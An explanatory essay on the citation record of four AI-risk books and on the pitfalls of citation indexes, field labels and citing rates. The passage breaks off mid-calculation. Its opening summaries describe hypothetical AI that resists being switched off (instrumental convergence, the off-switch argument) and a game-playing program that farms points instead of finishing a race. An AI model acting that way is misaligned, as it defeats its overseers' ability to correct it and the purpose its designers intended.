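# Which academic fields cite the AI risk books of 2014–2020, and what that shows

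## What are the four books, and what can a citation to one of them mean?

Between 2014 and 2020, four books brought worries about advanced artificial intelligence to a wide readership: *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Human Compatible* (2019) by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, *The Precipice* (2020) by the philosopher Toby Ord, and *The Alignment Problem* (2020) by the science writer Brian Christian. Scholars in several disciplines now cite them, and those citations are the main public evidence of which parts of universities the books reached. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing what each book argues and how little a citation records.

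### The four books

Bostrom is a philosopher, and when Oxford University Press published *Superintelligence* he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, a centre at the University of Oxford for research on very large risks. He had no particular public in mind, and in the interview *Letter from Utopia* he describes his target reader as "an earlier version of myself". Later papers are most likely to cite the book for two claims and the problem that follows from them. Bostrom had already published both claims in a 2012 journal article, *The Superintelligent Will*, which shares its title with a chapter of the book. The orthogonality thesis is that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal (one that an agent pursues for its own sake), so a highly intelligent agent need not have good goals. The instrumental convergence thesis, as worded in the article's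 abstract, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. For example, a machine whose only goal was to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, would still have a reason to acquire computing hardware and to avoid being switched off. If both claims are true, a machine far more capable than its makers is dangerous unless they have found a way, beforehand, to limit what it can do or to shape its goals. Bostrom calls the problem of finding such a way the control problem.

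Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard textbook on AI. Viking, a trade publisher, published *Human Compatible* for general readers. In it, Russell criticises what he calls the standard model of AI research, in which engineers fix an objective and the machine pursues it as well as it can. If the engineers leave out something people care about, a more capable machine does more damage. Russell proposes machines that aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain what those preferences are, and learn about them from human behaviour.

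The uncertainty changes how such a machine treats its off-switch, and Russell shows this with small numbers. Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth something between −40 and +60 to its owner, with every value equally likely. If it simply acts, the expected value is +10. If it lets the owner decide, she blocks the action 40% of the time, for a value of 0, and the other 60% of the time the action is worth 30 on average, which makes +18. For any action of unknown worth $U$,

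$$E[\max(U,0)] \ge \max(E[U],0),$$

so a robot that trusts its owner's judgement never loses, on average, by leaving the switch in her hands. The advantage vanishes if the robot is certain of $U$, and it shrinks if the owner makes mistakes.

Ord, a philosopher who also worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote *The Precipice* for general readers and put much of the detail into notes and appendices. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse without recovery or a permanent tyranny would also count. AI takes up only part of one chapter in a book that also covers asteroids, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The book is still a natural source for risk estimates. Ord puts the chance that AI with the wrong goals causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years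 at about one in ten, compared with one in a thousand for nuclear war and one in six for all risks together. These are judgements, and he asks readers to trust them only to the order of magnitude. For AI, he starts from roughly even odds that machines will outperform people at almost every task within the century, so his estimate implies about a one-in-five chance of catastrophe if they do.

Christian, a writer who studied computer science and philosophy, wrote *The Alignment Problem* for the general public, and W. W. Norton published it. He tells the history of machine learning through researchers whose systems did what their training rewarded but not what the designers meant. In one case, designers rewarded a program for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it circled a harbour collecting points without ever finishing the race. In another, a model trained on hospital records learned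 that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. That was true in the records because doctors sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the people in most danger. Christian gives much of his space to biased risk scores in criminal courts and gender stereotypes in language software, so a paper on fairness can cite him for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. This is much less likely with the other three books.

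### What a citation records

A citation is an entry in one work's reference list that points to another work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how AI might bring about a civilisational disaster, lists both *The Precipice* and *Human Compatible*, along with Charles Perrow's study of industrial accidents and technical guidance from the US standards institute. The entries give author, title, publisher and year, but don't show whether the paper relies on Ord's *The Precipice* or only mentions it. Publication details can also differ between papers. This list gives Grand Central Publishing as Ord's publisher, while *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives Hachette Books.

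Someone, or some program, has to recognise that those two entries are the same book. Citation indexes do this as part of recording which works cite which, so that a reader can start from *The Precipice* and list the later works that cite it. The commonly used indexes are Google Scholar, Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex, and none is complete. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), which covers scholarship on whether AI systems deserve moral consideration, reports that Google Scholar's "Cited by" tool sometimes left out works that its author knew cited the item in question.

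To say which disciplines cite a book, one also needs a field label, which is the discipline a database assigns to a paper based on its journal or its text. Web of Science uses the journal. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023), which traces citations between AI and neuroscience, relies on these labels. The researchers could keep only papers in journals that Web of Science covers, which left them 84% of their original citation network. Each remaining paper took the subject categories of its journal, so a philosopher's essay in a computing journal would count as computing.

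Subject labels become odd when a work sits between disciplines, as Bostrom's does. The library of East Carolina University shelves *Superintelligence* at Q335, the Library of Congress number for artificial intelligence. An online anthology of machine learning publications also lists the book, though it contains no experiments. Dominican University's repository files it under "History". Rankless' page *Nick Bostrom*, built on OpenAlex data, puts 22 of his 47 papers in astronomy and astrophysics and another 15 in cognitive neuroscience. These labels describe the cited author and his book, but the papers that cite him often sit between disciplines too, so any table of "citations by field" will contain some odd labels as well.

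### Five uses of a citation

We can see where a citing paper comes from by its field, and how it uses the book by reading the sentence around the citation. Scholars mostly use books like these in five ways. All the examples in the table are invented.

| Use | How to recognise it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing mention | An editor could delete the citation without changing the paper's argument or method | "Bostrom, Ord and many others have drawn attention to the effects of AI on society." |
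| Source of a term or definition | The paper borrows a word or a distinction and need not accept the book's conclusions | "By 'existential risk' we mean what Ord means by it." |
| Premise in an argument | The paper's conclusion weakens if the book is wrong | "Since, as Bostrom shows, almost any capable agent will resist shutdown, the law should hold its developers strictly liable." |
| Target of criticism | The paper sets out a claim from the book in order to reject or limit it | "Bostrom separates intelligence from goals, but an agent that reasons well would also revise its goals." |
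| Source of a problem | The paper turns a concern from the book into a model, a proof or an experiment | "Russell wants machines that defer to people; we train agents with an uncertain reward and count how often they accept a shutdown command." |

These kinds of citation can overlap or be hard to tell apart. A philosopher may use Ord's definition and criticize his estimate in the same paper, and a citation for a premise that nobody in the field disputes can look the same as a passing mention.

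Schemes of this kind go back to the 1970s, when administrators had begun to use citation counts to rate scientists, institutions and countries. In *Some Results on the Function and Quality of Citations* (1975), Michael Moravcsik and Poovanalingam Murugesan classified the references in thirty articles on theoretical high-energy physics by four questions. They asked whether the cited work supplied a concept or a tool, whether the citing paper needed it or made only a perfunctory acknowledgement that others had worked in the area, whether the citing paper built on it or offered an alternative, and whether the citing paper confirmed or disputed it. About two in five of the references were perfunctory. The category of passing mention comes from the second question, and the target of criticism from the fourth.

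Their figure does not transfer to other disciplines. In a follow-up, *Variation of the nature of citation measures with journals and scientific specialties*, Murugesan and Moravcsik (1978) tested whether the classification was reproducible and applied it to several specialties of theoretical physics. They found differences between specialties and between regions of the world, even within this one science, and law and philosophy are further apart than two branches of physics. *The History of AI Rights Research* suggests that differences in referencing habits between fields may partly explain why work on legal topics seems to attract more interest than abstract philosophical work.

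In "Cited Documents as Concept Symbols" (1978), the information scientist Henry Small argued that a much-cited paper becomes a symbol, which authors cite as shorthand for an idea, much as they would use a technical term. Garfield, Malin and Small describe the evidence, which came from chemistry, in *Citation Data as Science Indicators*. For each highly cited paper, the researchers sampled later papers that cited it and noted the words around the reference. The more often chemists cited a paper, the more alike those words generally were, until the reference stood for one named idea, such as Hammond's postulate, a rule about how reactions proceed.

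A chemistry paper is usually cited for one main idea. *Superintelligence* has fifteen chapters, and its citation count combines papers that may cite it for orthogonality, for the control problem, or only to show that serious people worry about AI.

Other works can also serve as symbols for a book's ideas. Garfield and colleagues point out that a later work that restates an idea in a more useful form can draw citations away from the original. A writer can cite either the 2012 article or the 2014 book for the orthogonality thesis, so a count of citations to the book misses everyone who chose the article. Russell and his co-authors had likewise published formal versions of the off-switch argument in technical papers before he explained it to the public.

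### Citing, reading and agreeing

A citation does not necessarily show that the citing author read the book or accepted its argument. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning researcher, opens his *review of superintelligence* (2016) by observing that people seemed to be quoting Bostrom "as gospel" on the dangers of AI, and gives this as a reason for reading him. T. D. Wilson (2017), in his review of the book, called it an interesting but difficult read and suggested that casual readers might do better with a few reviews that summarise the arguments. A scholar who took that advice could still cite the book accurately without having read it.

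A citation need not mean agreement, and Garfield and colleagues warn against confusing an important work with a correct one. Their example is polywater, a supposed new form of water that turned out not to exist. Some of the papers that announced it drew many citations from chemists who disputed them. People can also agree with a book without citing it. Elon Musk endorsed Bostrom's warning in August 2014, weeks after the book came out in Britain, and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Public endorsements like this don't appear in reference lists, and an argument can also reach a laboratory through colleagues or other papers.

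Citations directly show only which fields the works citing these four books belong to, and which of the five uses those works make of them. Whether people in those fields read the books or came to believe them must be inferred, and a few papers whose arguments depend on one of the books are much better evidence that they did than a long list of passing mentions.

Brief searches in October 2026 found no study that sorts the citations of all four books by discipline, though one may exist. The closest match was *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities* (2021), a review of academic writing on whether artificial beings could have moral standing. It tabulates works and their citations by the discipline of each cited work's lead author, so the table shows which fields produced the much-cited works but not which fields cited them. Bostrom's 2014 book also has a large effect on the totals.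 It had 2,513 citations on Google Scholar, while the other reviewed works had 5,992 combined. Works by philosophers and ethicists account for about 35% of the citations without the book and 54% with it.

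## How many citations do the books have, and how reliable are the counts?

Google Scholar shows a citation count for almost any well-known book, but the count keeps changing, so a figure is useful only if it has a recorded date. Brief searches in October 2026 found dated figures for only one of the four books, *Superintelligence*. They found none for *Human Compatible*, *The Precipice* or *The Alignment Problem* in Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex or PhilPapers, an index of philosophy.

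The two citation counts for *Superintelligence* differ by a factor of four, and the more recent one is smaller. *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, a 2021 review of writing on artificial beings, gave a Google Scholar count of 2,513. AcademicInfluence.com, a site that ranks scholars, displayed 611 in January 2026. The site doesn't date its count, which may be some years old. But a book doesn't lose three quarters of its citations, so most of the gap probably comes from which papers each source counts.

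Counts for an author's whole output vary even more. Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae* gives a total of more than 31,000 citations, without naming an index. AcademicInfluence.com's figures for his individual works add up to roughly 8,000, and his Rankless profile, which uses OpenAlex data, shows about 3,100. Rankless also has a profile of Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice*.

| What the figure counts | Source | Citations | Date of reading |
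|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* | Google Scholar, as the 2021 review reports it | 2,513 | 2021 or shortly before |
| *Superintelligence* | AcademicInfluence.com | 611 | On the site in January 2026 |
| All of Bostrom's work | Bostrom | More than 31,000 | Copy of July 2025 |
| All of Bostrom's work | AcademicInfluence.com, added up | About 8,000 | On the site in January 2026 |
| Bostrom's papers in OpenAlex | Rankless | About 3,100 | June 2026 |
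| Ord's papers in OpenAlex | Rankless | 380 | May 2026 |

None of these sources gives yearly counts for a book, so they can't show whether scholars cited the books more often after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The closest evidence is an older copy of Bostrom's Rankless profile, from May 2025, which lists 2,900 citations, about 200 fewer than the profile showed thirteen months later. Both numbers are rounded and cover everything in the profile, including work on human enhancement and the simulation argument. Rankless also counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited, which usually takes a while for a new paper, so a recent surge of interest would show up late.

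Even a good yearly series of citation counts would need adjusting, because the number of papers about AI was already growing fast. Hajkowicz, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence adoption in the physical sciences, natural sciences, life sciences*, searched 137 million peer-reviewed publications for AI-related phrases and found that AI publishing grew by an average of 26% a year in the five years to 2021. At that pace, yearly output more than triples in five years ($1.26^5 \approx 3.2$). If a fixed fraction of AI papers cited *Human Compatible*, its new citations per year would also more than triple, even if AI researchers cared about it no more than before. A rise in citations after 2022 would therefore be weak evidence that ChatGPT led scholars to these books. The fraction of each year's AI papers that cite them would be a better measure.

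### Which papers an index covers

An index can count a citation only if it has a record of the citing paper and its reference list. In one of the largest comparisons of indexes, *Google Scholar, Web of Science, and Scopus* (2018), Alberto Martín-Martín and colleagues collected about 2.4 million citations to 2,299 highly cited English-language documents from 2006. Depending on the subject area, Google Scholar had 93% to 96% of these citations, Scopus 35% to 77%, and Web of Science 27% to 73%. Between 48% and 65% of the citations that only Google Scholar had came from outside journals, including theses, books, conference papers and unpublished manuscripts, and many were in languages other than English.

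Their 2021 follow-up compared six sources. Google Scholar had 88% of all the citations, Scopus 57% and Web of Science 52%. Microsoft Academic, whose data OpenAlex later used as its starting point, had 60%.

In a more recent test, *Reference coverage analysis of OpenAlex compared to Web of Science and Scopus*, Culbert and colleagues (2025) examined 16.8 million recent publications that all three databases contain and found that OpenAlex recorded their references about as fully as the other two. That is reassuring for mainstream journal articles, but it is little evidence about theses or books that Scopus and Web of Science lack, which may well include a philosopher's monograph on AI.

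These gaps affect fields differently. Philosophers and legal scholars publish many books and chapters, so an index that covers journals well but books poorly will undercount their citations. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences and post preprints, so an index that leaves out preprints will undercount theirs. Researchers also create gaps when they choose which types of document to keep. Hajkowicz and colleagues started from 224 million records in The Lens, an open database of scholarship, and dropped 87 million that weren't peer-reviewed articles, books, chapters or conference papers. That filter makes sense for a study of how AI spread through science, but it would remove every thesis and preprint that cites Bostrom.

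Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, compared Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar on a literature close to these books. They collected their data on 26 January 2020, a few months after *Human Compatible* appeared and before the books by Ord and Christian, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They wrote search queries for eleven areas, from explainability to AI policy, adjusted them in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results was on topic, and then ran the same queries in all three indexes.

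They compared Web of Science, Google Scholar and Scopus only in words and didn't publish how many papers each returned. Web of Science returned especially few. Google Scholar returned the most, including important preprints, but the quality varied a lot and the results were hard to explore. They considered Scopus the best compromise, but they had tuned their queries there, which may have given it an advantage.

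Of the documents Juric and colleagues identified, 47.71% were conference papers, 39.89% were journal articles, and under 7% were books or book chapters. The published percentages add up to 101, so at least one is slightly off. An index limited to journals would have missed more than half of this literature, and probably a larger share of its technical work. They add that a considerable amount of interesting work never reached peer-reviewed outlets. Some of it stayed in preprints, blog posts, or the comments below them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI safety, had decided to keep most of its research private. Indexes don't include citations in private documents and rarely include those in blog comments.

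Their queries also show why a text search can't replace a citation count. They searched for "alignment problem" to find work on value alignment in general, and a paper can use that phrase without any connection to Christian's book. They placed any paper that matched "superintelligence" and "risk" under AI ethics. Scopus's all-fields search normally includes reference lists, so a computer scientist's paper that merely cited *Superintelligence* could have ended up in that category.

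### One book in several records

References to the same book can differ in subtitle and date as well as publisher, which makes them harder for an index to match. *Brian Christian Publishes The Alignment Problem* (2020), an announcement from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, gives the subtitle as "Machine Learning and Human Values". Human Journey's *The Alignment Problem* gives "How Can Artificial Intelligence Learn Human Values?" for the same book. The Social Science Research Council's MediaWell dates *Superintelligence* to 2016, though it first came out in 2014.

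Errors and variants of this kind spread easily. The *Record Citations* page in Finna, a Finnish library catalogue, offers ready-made references to *The Precipice* in four styles, all giving the year as 2021 and the publisher as Bloomsbury. An author who copies one of them cites a different year and publisher from those of the 2020 American edition. Translations add more variants, because a translated book often has a new title, and Bostrom reports that his writings have appeared in more than 30 languages.

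If the matching fails, one work's citations are split between two or more records. AcademicInfluence.com's list for Bostrom has several examples. "The Superintelligent Will", his 2012 article on orthogonality and instrumental convergence, appears once with 140 citations and once with 13. His paper on whether we live in a computer simulation seems to appear under two slightly different titles, with 397 and 244 citations. Counting only the larger record would miss 8% of the citations to the first paper and 38% of those to the second.

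The list also contains a record called "REV_ISS_WEB_GPOL_12403_8-2 135..148". This is probably a publisher's file name that a program mistook for a paper's title, since the last numbers match the volume, issue and pages of Bostrom's 2017 article on openness in AI development. *Superintelligence* also has stray records, for a set of excerpts and a "free PDF", but these have only six citations in total. Split records therefore explain little of the gap between 611 and 2,513, at least on this site.

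Errors can also inflate an author's citation count. The same list wrongly credits Bostrom with a 2014 petroleum engineering paper on how fracture fluid damages permeability, which has 44 citations.

### Field labels and the Bostrom profile

Hajkowicz and colleagues took their field labels from journals. Their classification links each journal's serial number to one or more of 333 fields. This is simple and consistent, but most preprints and many books have no serial number. Also, papers in journals with two labels can be counted twice. Suppose 100 papers cite a book, with 70 in computing journals and 60 in philosophy journals, including 30 in journals with both labels. The two shares then add up to 130%, unless the researcher counts each of the 30 papers as half a paper in each field.

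OpenAlex relies more on text. Its software assigns topics to a paper based on its title, abstract, journal name and cited works. It can therefore label preprints and chapters, but it can badly mislabel papers on unusual subjects. For example, Rankless puts 22 of Bostrom's papers in astronomy. His *Curriculum Vitae* lists only one article in an astrophysics journal, so the journals can't explain the 22. But he has written a good deal about doomsday arguments, the beginnings of the universe and the apparent absence of other civilisations. The software seems to have classified the papers by their vocabulary, even though they were philosophy.

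This profile is not reliable evidence of how scholars received *Superintelligence*. It gives no separate figure for the book. Google Scholar alone had 2,513 citations to *Superintelligence* by 2021, about four fifths of the 3,100 that the profile has for all 47 papers, so the profile is missing either the book or most of its citations. Bostrom's own citation count is ten times higher than the profile's, and he lists about 200 publications.

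Rankless's profile of Bostrom seems to present the topics of his own papers as the topics of the papers that cite him. According to the profile, he is "often cited by papers focused on Space Science and Extraterrestrial Life (22 papers)", then on neuroethics (13) and on philosophy (4). The profile gives the same numbers for the topics of his own papers, and 39 papers could hardly account for 3,100 citations. On Ord's page, the figures for his own topics and for the papers that cite him are also identical.

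Ord's labels are misleading in a different direction. Rankless describes him first as a scholar of artificial intelligence, but that label rests on only four papers, in a topic that combines computability and logic with AI algorithms. The page doesn't mention *The Precipice*, though a reader might take the label as a sign that AI researchers cite the book. Rankless does warn there that OpenAlex has incomplete records, errors in distinguishing authors and delayed updates. Any study that uses OpenAlex data, including a recent review of existential-risk research, has to check for these problems.

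Google Scholar would be the natural alternative because its coverage is much better, but its citations are among the hardest to break down by discipline. As Hajkowicz and colleagues point out, it has no public interface for collecting its data automatically, and searching by hand isn't practical for thousands of papers.

### Citing share and citing rate

Suppose someone solved all these problems and had a correct label for every citing paper. There would still be two ways to compare fields, and they can give opposite answers. For a field $f$ with $n_f$ papers, of which $c_f$ cite the book,

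$$\text{citing share} = \frac{c_f}{\text{all citing papers}}, \qquad \text{citing rate} = \frac{c_f}{n_f}.$$

The numbers below are invented, and for simplicity no other field cites the book.

| | Computer science | Philosophy |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the field | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Papers that cite the book | 400 | 200 |
| Citing share | 67% | 33% |
| Citing rate | 2 per 1,000 | 20 per 1,000 |

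The papers citing the book are mainly in computer science, but a philosophy paper is ten times as likely as a computer science paper to cite it. The citation rate, meaning the proportion of a field's papers that cite the book, is usually the better measure of whether a discipline took up an argument, because a very large field can supply most of a book's citations even when almost none of its papers cite it.

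The rate is also more sensitive to mislabeled papers, especially in a small field. Suppose 100 of the 400 computer science papers are by philosophers who published in computing journals. Correcting their labels would give each field 300 citing papers. The rate would fall from 2 to 1.5 per 1,000 in computer science and rise from 20 to about 30 per 1,000 in philosophy.

The rates also depend on whether we divide by all of a field's papers or only those about AI. Using only AI papers may seem fairer, since most papers in either field have nothing to do with AI. Hajkowicz and colleagues report that in 2021 AI-related papers made up 25.7% of publications in computer science and 3.2% in the arts and humanities. At those percentages, the invented computer science field would have 51,400 AI papers and the invented philosophy field 320. If all the citing papers were also about AI, the rates would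 become about 8 and 625 per 1,000 AI papers, and the gap would grow from tenfold to eightyfold. The assumption that all the citing papers are about AI is doubtful for *Superintelligence* and clearly wrong for *The Precipice*, since a philosopher who writes about pandemics or future generations can cite Ord without mentioning AI.

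## How do philosophy, ethics and existential-risk research use the books?

One would expect these books to matter most in existential-risk research. Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in a 2002 article, and Ord's subtitle is "Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity". The AI ethics literature is larger and more practical, and it mostly cites other works. Philosophers write in both fields, and some have examined the books' arguments premise by premise.

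### The map of existential-risk research

Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) tried to map this whole field in *The state of global catastrophic risk research*. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex for documents containing "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", a broader term that also covers disasters from which humanity could recover. They found 3,437 documents. They dropped roughly half because their references didn't usably connect them to the rest, and others because they used "existential risk" for something else, such as the danger of an illness to one patient. That left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

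Jehn and colleagues name leading journals for three clusters. For the other seven, the table gives the journal of one paper from the cluster.

| Cluster | Typical subjects | Journal |
|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, methods, duties to future people | *Futures* (leading) |
| Artificial intelligence | Types of AI risk, moral status of machines | *AI & Society* (leading) |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in judging rare disasters | *AI & Society* (leading) |
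| Climate change | Paths from warming to global catastrophe | *Journal of Peace Research* |
| Governance | International institutions, geoengineering | *AI & Society* |
| Pandemics | Lessons of COVID-19 and earlier outbreaks | *Political Studies* |
| Transhumanism | Moral enhancement of human beings | *Health Care Analysis* |
| Global resilience and food security | Feeding people after a catastrophe | *Risk Analysis* |
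| Risk management and mitigation | Supply chains, linked crises | *Progress in Disaster Science* |
| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology, horizon scans | *eLife* |

They write that *Futures* appears only in the Foundations cluster, and *AI & Society* only in the clusters on AI and on reasoning. But under Reasoning and risk they discuss a *Futures* article about the Human Brain Project, and under Governance an *AI & Society* article that proposes a peace treaty to keep superintelligence out of war. Presumably they mean the most common journals in each cluster. None of the journals in the table is a technical machine learning venue.

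The literature grew from about 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and around a quarter of each year's output is about AI.

### How much a famous book binds papers together

The clusters come from bibliographic coupling, which measures how alike two papers are by the references they share. Jehn and colleagues combined it with fractional counting, which divides the weight of a shared reference by the number of times the whole collection cites it.

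If 300 papers cite *Superintelligence*, the book adds 1/300 to the strength of the link between any two of them. A report that only two papers cite adds 1/2 to theirs, 150 times as much. This is sensible because two authors who cite the same obscure report probably work on the same problem, while two who cite *Superintelligence* may have little else in common.

The book links each pair of papers only weakly, but many weak links can add up. If 100 of the 300 papers are in the Foundations cluster and another 100 are in the AI cluster, there are 10,000 pairs with one paper in each. Each pair adds 1/300 to the overlap between the two clusters, for a total of about 33. It would take 67 obscure reports, each linking one such pair, to add as much.

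The two largest overlaps on the map are between Foundations and AI and between Foundations and Climate change. Jehn and colleagues think Foundations overlaps so much with AI because many early scholars of existential risk were particularly interested in advanced AI. That is plausible, but heavy citation of *Superintelligence* in both clusters would also produce some of the overlap, and a total doesn't show how much.

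Fractional counting also affects which papers appear on the map. A paper whose only shared reference is *Superintelligence*, which 299 other papers also cite, has links that add up to 299/300. The team removed every paper with a total below 2, so a medical ethics paper that borrowed Ord's definition and cited nothing else from the field would not appear. The map therefore covers people who work on existential risk much better than people in other fields who took an idea from one of the books.

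### The standing of *The Precipice* and *Superintelligence*

Jehn and colleagues used citation counts and OpenAlex's relevance score to find the most prominent works. The top three were Bostrom's 2002 article, the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks* that he edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, and *The Precipice*. Jehn and colleagues add that *Superintelligence* has more citations than any of these. Their comparison doesn't include *Human Compatible* or *The Alignment Problem*.

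All three top works have one of the two search phrases in their title or subtitle. The method favours such titles because OpenAlex bases its relevance score partly on how well a work matches the search words. *Superintelligence* has neither phrase in its title, which may be why it needed a separate mention. It has a larger citation count, but that count covers every field in OpenAlex, so the book may or may not be the most cited within existential-risk research.

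Oddly, *The Precipice* is in the cluster on food security. Jehn and colleagues suggest that both take a very interdisciplinary view of catastrophe. But bibliographic coupling groups works by what they cite, so the book's position reflects Ord's sources and shows little about his readers.

The choice of search terms is a more serious limit, because the team selected papers by the vocabulary that Bostrom and Ord spread. The search misses a philosopher who adopts Russell's case for machines with uncertain goals but never writes "existential risk". It also covered full texts where OpenAlex had them, so a paper might have qualified only because its reference list included Ord's subtitle. The search method therefore partly produced the finding that Bostrom and Ord are highly regarded in this literature. That finding is good evidence about people who already use the field's terms, but weak evidence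 about philosophy as a whole.

The software also failed to connect some critiques of the field to the main group, including one of the sharpest, *Democratising Risk* by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2021). The likely cause is missing or incorrect reference lists in OpenAlex, a problem Jehn and colleagues mention themselves, since a critique of this field can hardly avoid citing its best-known works. Many books and a large group of other critiques dropped out in the same way, and the team had to look for them by hand. Philosophers write a lot of books and critiques, so the 1,105 documents probably understate their part in the debate.

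The team also consists largely of insiders. Jehn and colleagues report that five of the nine authors work at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters or at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, two of the four institutions where they found many of the field's most prolific authors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on existential risk, paid for the research. The team decided by majority which clusters were relevant, and outsiders might have chosen differently. However, the team objects to the field's concentration on AI and its shortage of women, and Kemp is one of the nine, so they don't seem to have protected the field from criticism.

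### The books in AI ethics

Qiu, Cheng and Huang (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, analysed 6,084 English-language Web of Science articles from 2015 to 2025 that mention both artificial intelligence and ethics in their title, abstract or keywords. They used co-citation, which links two works, or two authors, when later papers cite both.

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, is the most cited author with 479 citations, followed by Anna Jobin, who compared ethics guidelines from around the world, with 337. Bostrom is third with 245, and "Russell S" is fifth with 212. If each citation of an author comes from a different article, about 4% of this literature cites Bostrom and 3.5% cites Russell.

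Qiu and colleagues credit all of Bostrom's 245 citations to *Superintelligence*, but their table counts citations by author, and ethicists also cite his other work, such as a 2014 chapter on the ethics of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They seem to make the same mistake with Floridi, crediting his 479 citations to the EU's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* and then, in the next paragraph, giving the same guidelines 256. Russell's number is even less informative about *Human Compatible*, because an ethicist who needs a definition of AI may well cite his textbook.

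Bostrom also has the highest betweenness centrality of the twenty authors in the table, at 0.81. An author's betweenness centrality is roughly the share of the shortest routes between other authors in the network that pass through that author. If A is linked to B and B to C, but A and C are not directly linked, B scores 1. Bostrom's high score suggests that papers on otherwise separate subjects cite him. Floridi has almost twice as many citations but scores only 0.48. The exact values deserve little weight, since Qiu and colleagues pruned the weaker links from some of their networks, and pruning can exaggerate such scores.

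When they turn from authors to individual works, however, they name none of the four books among the leading documents, and so place none in a cluster. The clusters they describe cover algorithmic bias, particularly in medicine, and generative AI and large language models. The works they single out include Jobin's comparison of guidelines and a 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues on the dangers of large language models.

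Ethicists do cite books for general readers. Citations to *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil's book about the harm algorithms do to poor people, rose sharply from 2020. The four books may be absent partly because of a software setting. Qiu and colleagues report using a five-year look-back for their map of institutions, which normally makes the program ignore older references. If they kept that setting for the map of documents, a 2023 article's citation of *Superintelligence* would not count. The surge they report for a 2018 article by Floridi ends in 2023, as it would under such a limit. Citations to *The Precipice* and *The Alignment Problem*, both published in 2020, would have counted through 2025, so the absence of these two books is somewhat better evidence that AI ethicists don't often cite them.

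*Ethical and social dynamics in artificial intelligence and society* (Tararina, Gorshkova and colleagues, 2026) covered more papers, with 10,500 from Web of Science and 9,860 from Scopus, published between 2020 and early 2025. It ranked only articles from these two collections, so even a heavily cited book could not appear in its lists.

Their results are more useful on journals and themes. *AI & Society* published more of these papers than any other journal in both databases, and it also ranks first in the data of Qiu and colleagues. The journal is therefore a main outlet for both AI ethics and existential-risk research on AI, whether or not the two groups cite each other. On the thematic map for Scopus, "machine ethics" and "responsibility" fall in or near the area for emerging or declining topics. Tararina and colleagues suggest that interest may be moving from abstract philosophy towards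 governance and policy. If they are right, the rate at which AI ethics papers cite Bostrom would fall even if philosophers cited him as often as before, because most new papers would be about other topics.

Superintelligence is still a topic in the field. According to a summary by Tararina and colleagues, *AI Ethics*, another bibliometric study (Gao and colleagues, 2024), lists the possible threat of superintelligence as one of seven main issues, next to privacy, fairness and transparency. But this list doesn't measure how many people write about each issue. Neither "superintelligence" nor "existential risk" is among the twenty most frequent keywords that Qiu and colleagues found, while "health", "higher education" and "generative AI" are.

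### From passing mention to premise

The works below are a handful that use the books in different ways, so they can't show how common each use is.

Book reviews differ from other citations because the reviewer has normally read the book and discusses little else. Paul Thorn reviewed *Superintelligence* for the philosophy journal *Minds and Machines* in 2015, and Miles Brundage reviewed it for *Futures* that same year. Benedikt Namdar and Thomas Pölzler reviewed *The Precipice* for *Ethical Theory and Moral Practice* in 2021. Such reviews show that the books received attention in philosophy journals, but they add only a few citations to the total.

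Jehn and colleagues themselves use Ord's *The Precipice* in several ways, which a citation index records as one citation. Their first sentence cites it in passing, with three other works, for the claim that many scholars see this as a time of extraordinary global risk. They later cite it for its definition of existential risk. They also present it as one of the clearest examples of studying hazards one at a time, and then list objections to that approach.

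They suspect that most clusters cite the field's founding texts for their definitions. They also observe that many fields raise existential risk only as a discussion point. They don't count either kind of use, but if they are right, few of these citations depend on the books' arguments.

In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor (2017) take a premise as well as a term from Bostrom's book. The premise is that a superintelligent machine could come to determine the future. They argue that extinction is not the only outcome to fear, because people or other minds might survive in enormous numbers and suffer. One possibility they consider is what Bostrom calls mind crime, in which a machine harms conscious beings that exist only as simulations inside it. Sotala and Gloor judge risks of suffering on this scale comparable to extinction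 in both probability and severity. If Bostrom is wrong that a machine could gain that much power, much of their argument fails.

### A calculation from *The Precipice*

David Thorstad (2023), in *High Risk, Low Reward*, takes a simple model that Ord uses in an appendix and draws an uncomfortable conclusion from it. Suppose every century that humanity survives is worth $v$, and the risk of existential catastrophe is $r$ in every century. The expected value of the future is then

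$$V = v\sum_{i=1}^{\infty}(1-r)^i = v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

With Ord's estimate of one in six for the next hundred years, and the same risk in every later century, $V$ is only five centuries' worth of value. Now suppose we remove a fraction $f$ of this century's risk and leave the later risk unchanged. The chance of survival rises by $fr$, and survival is worth $v/r$, so the gain is

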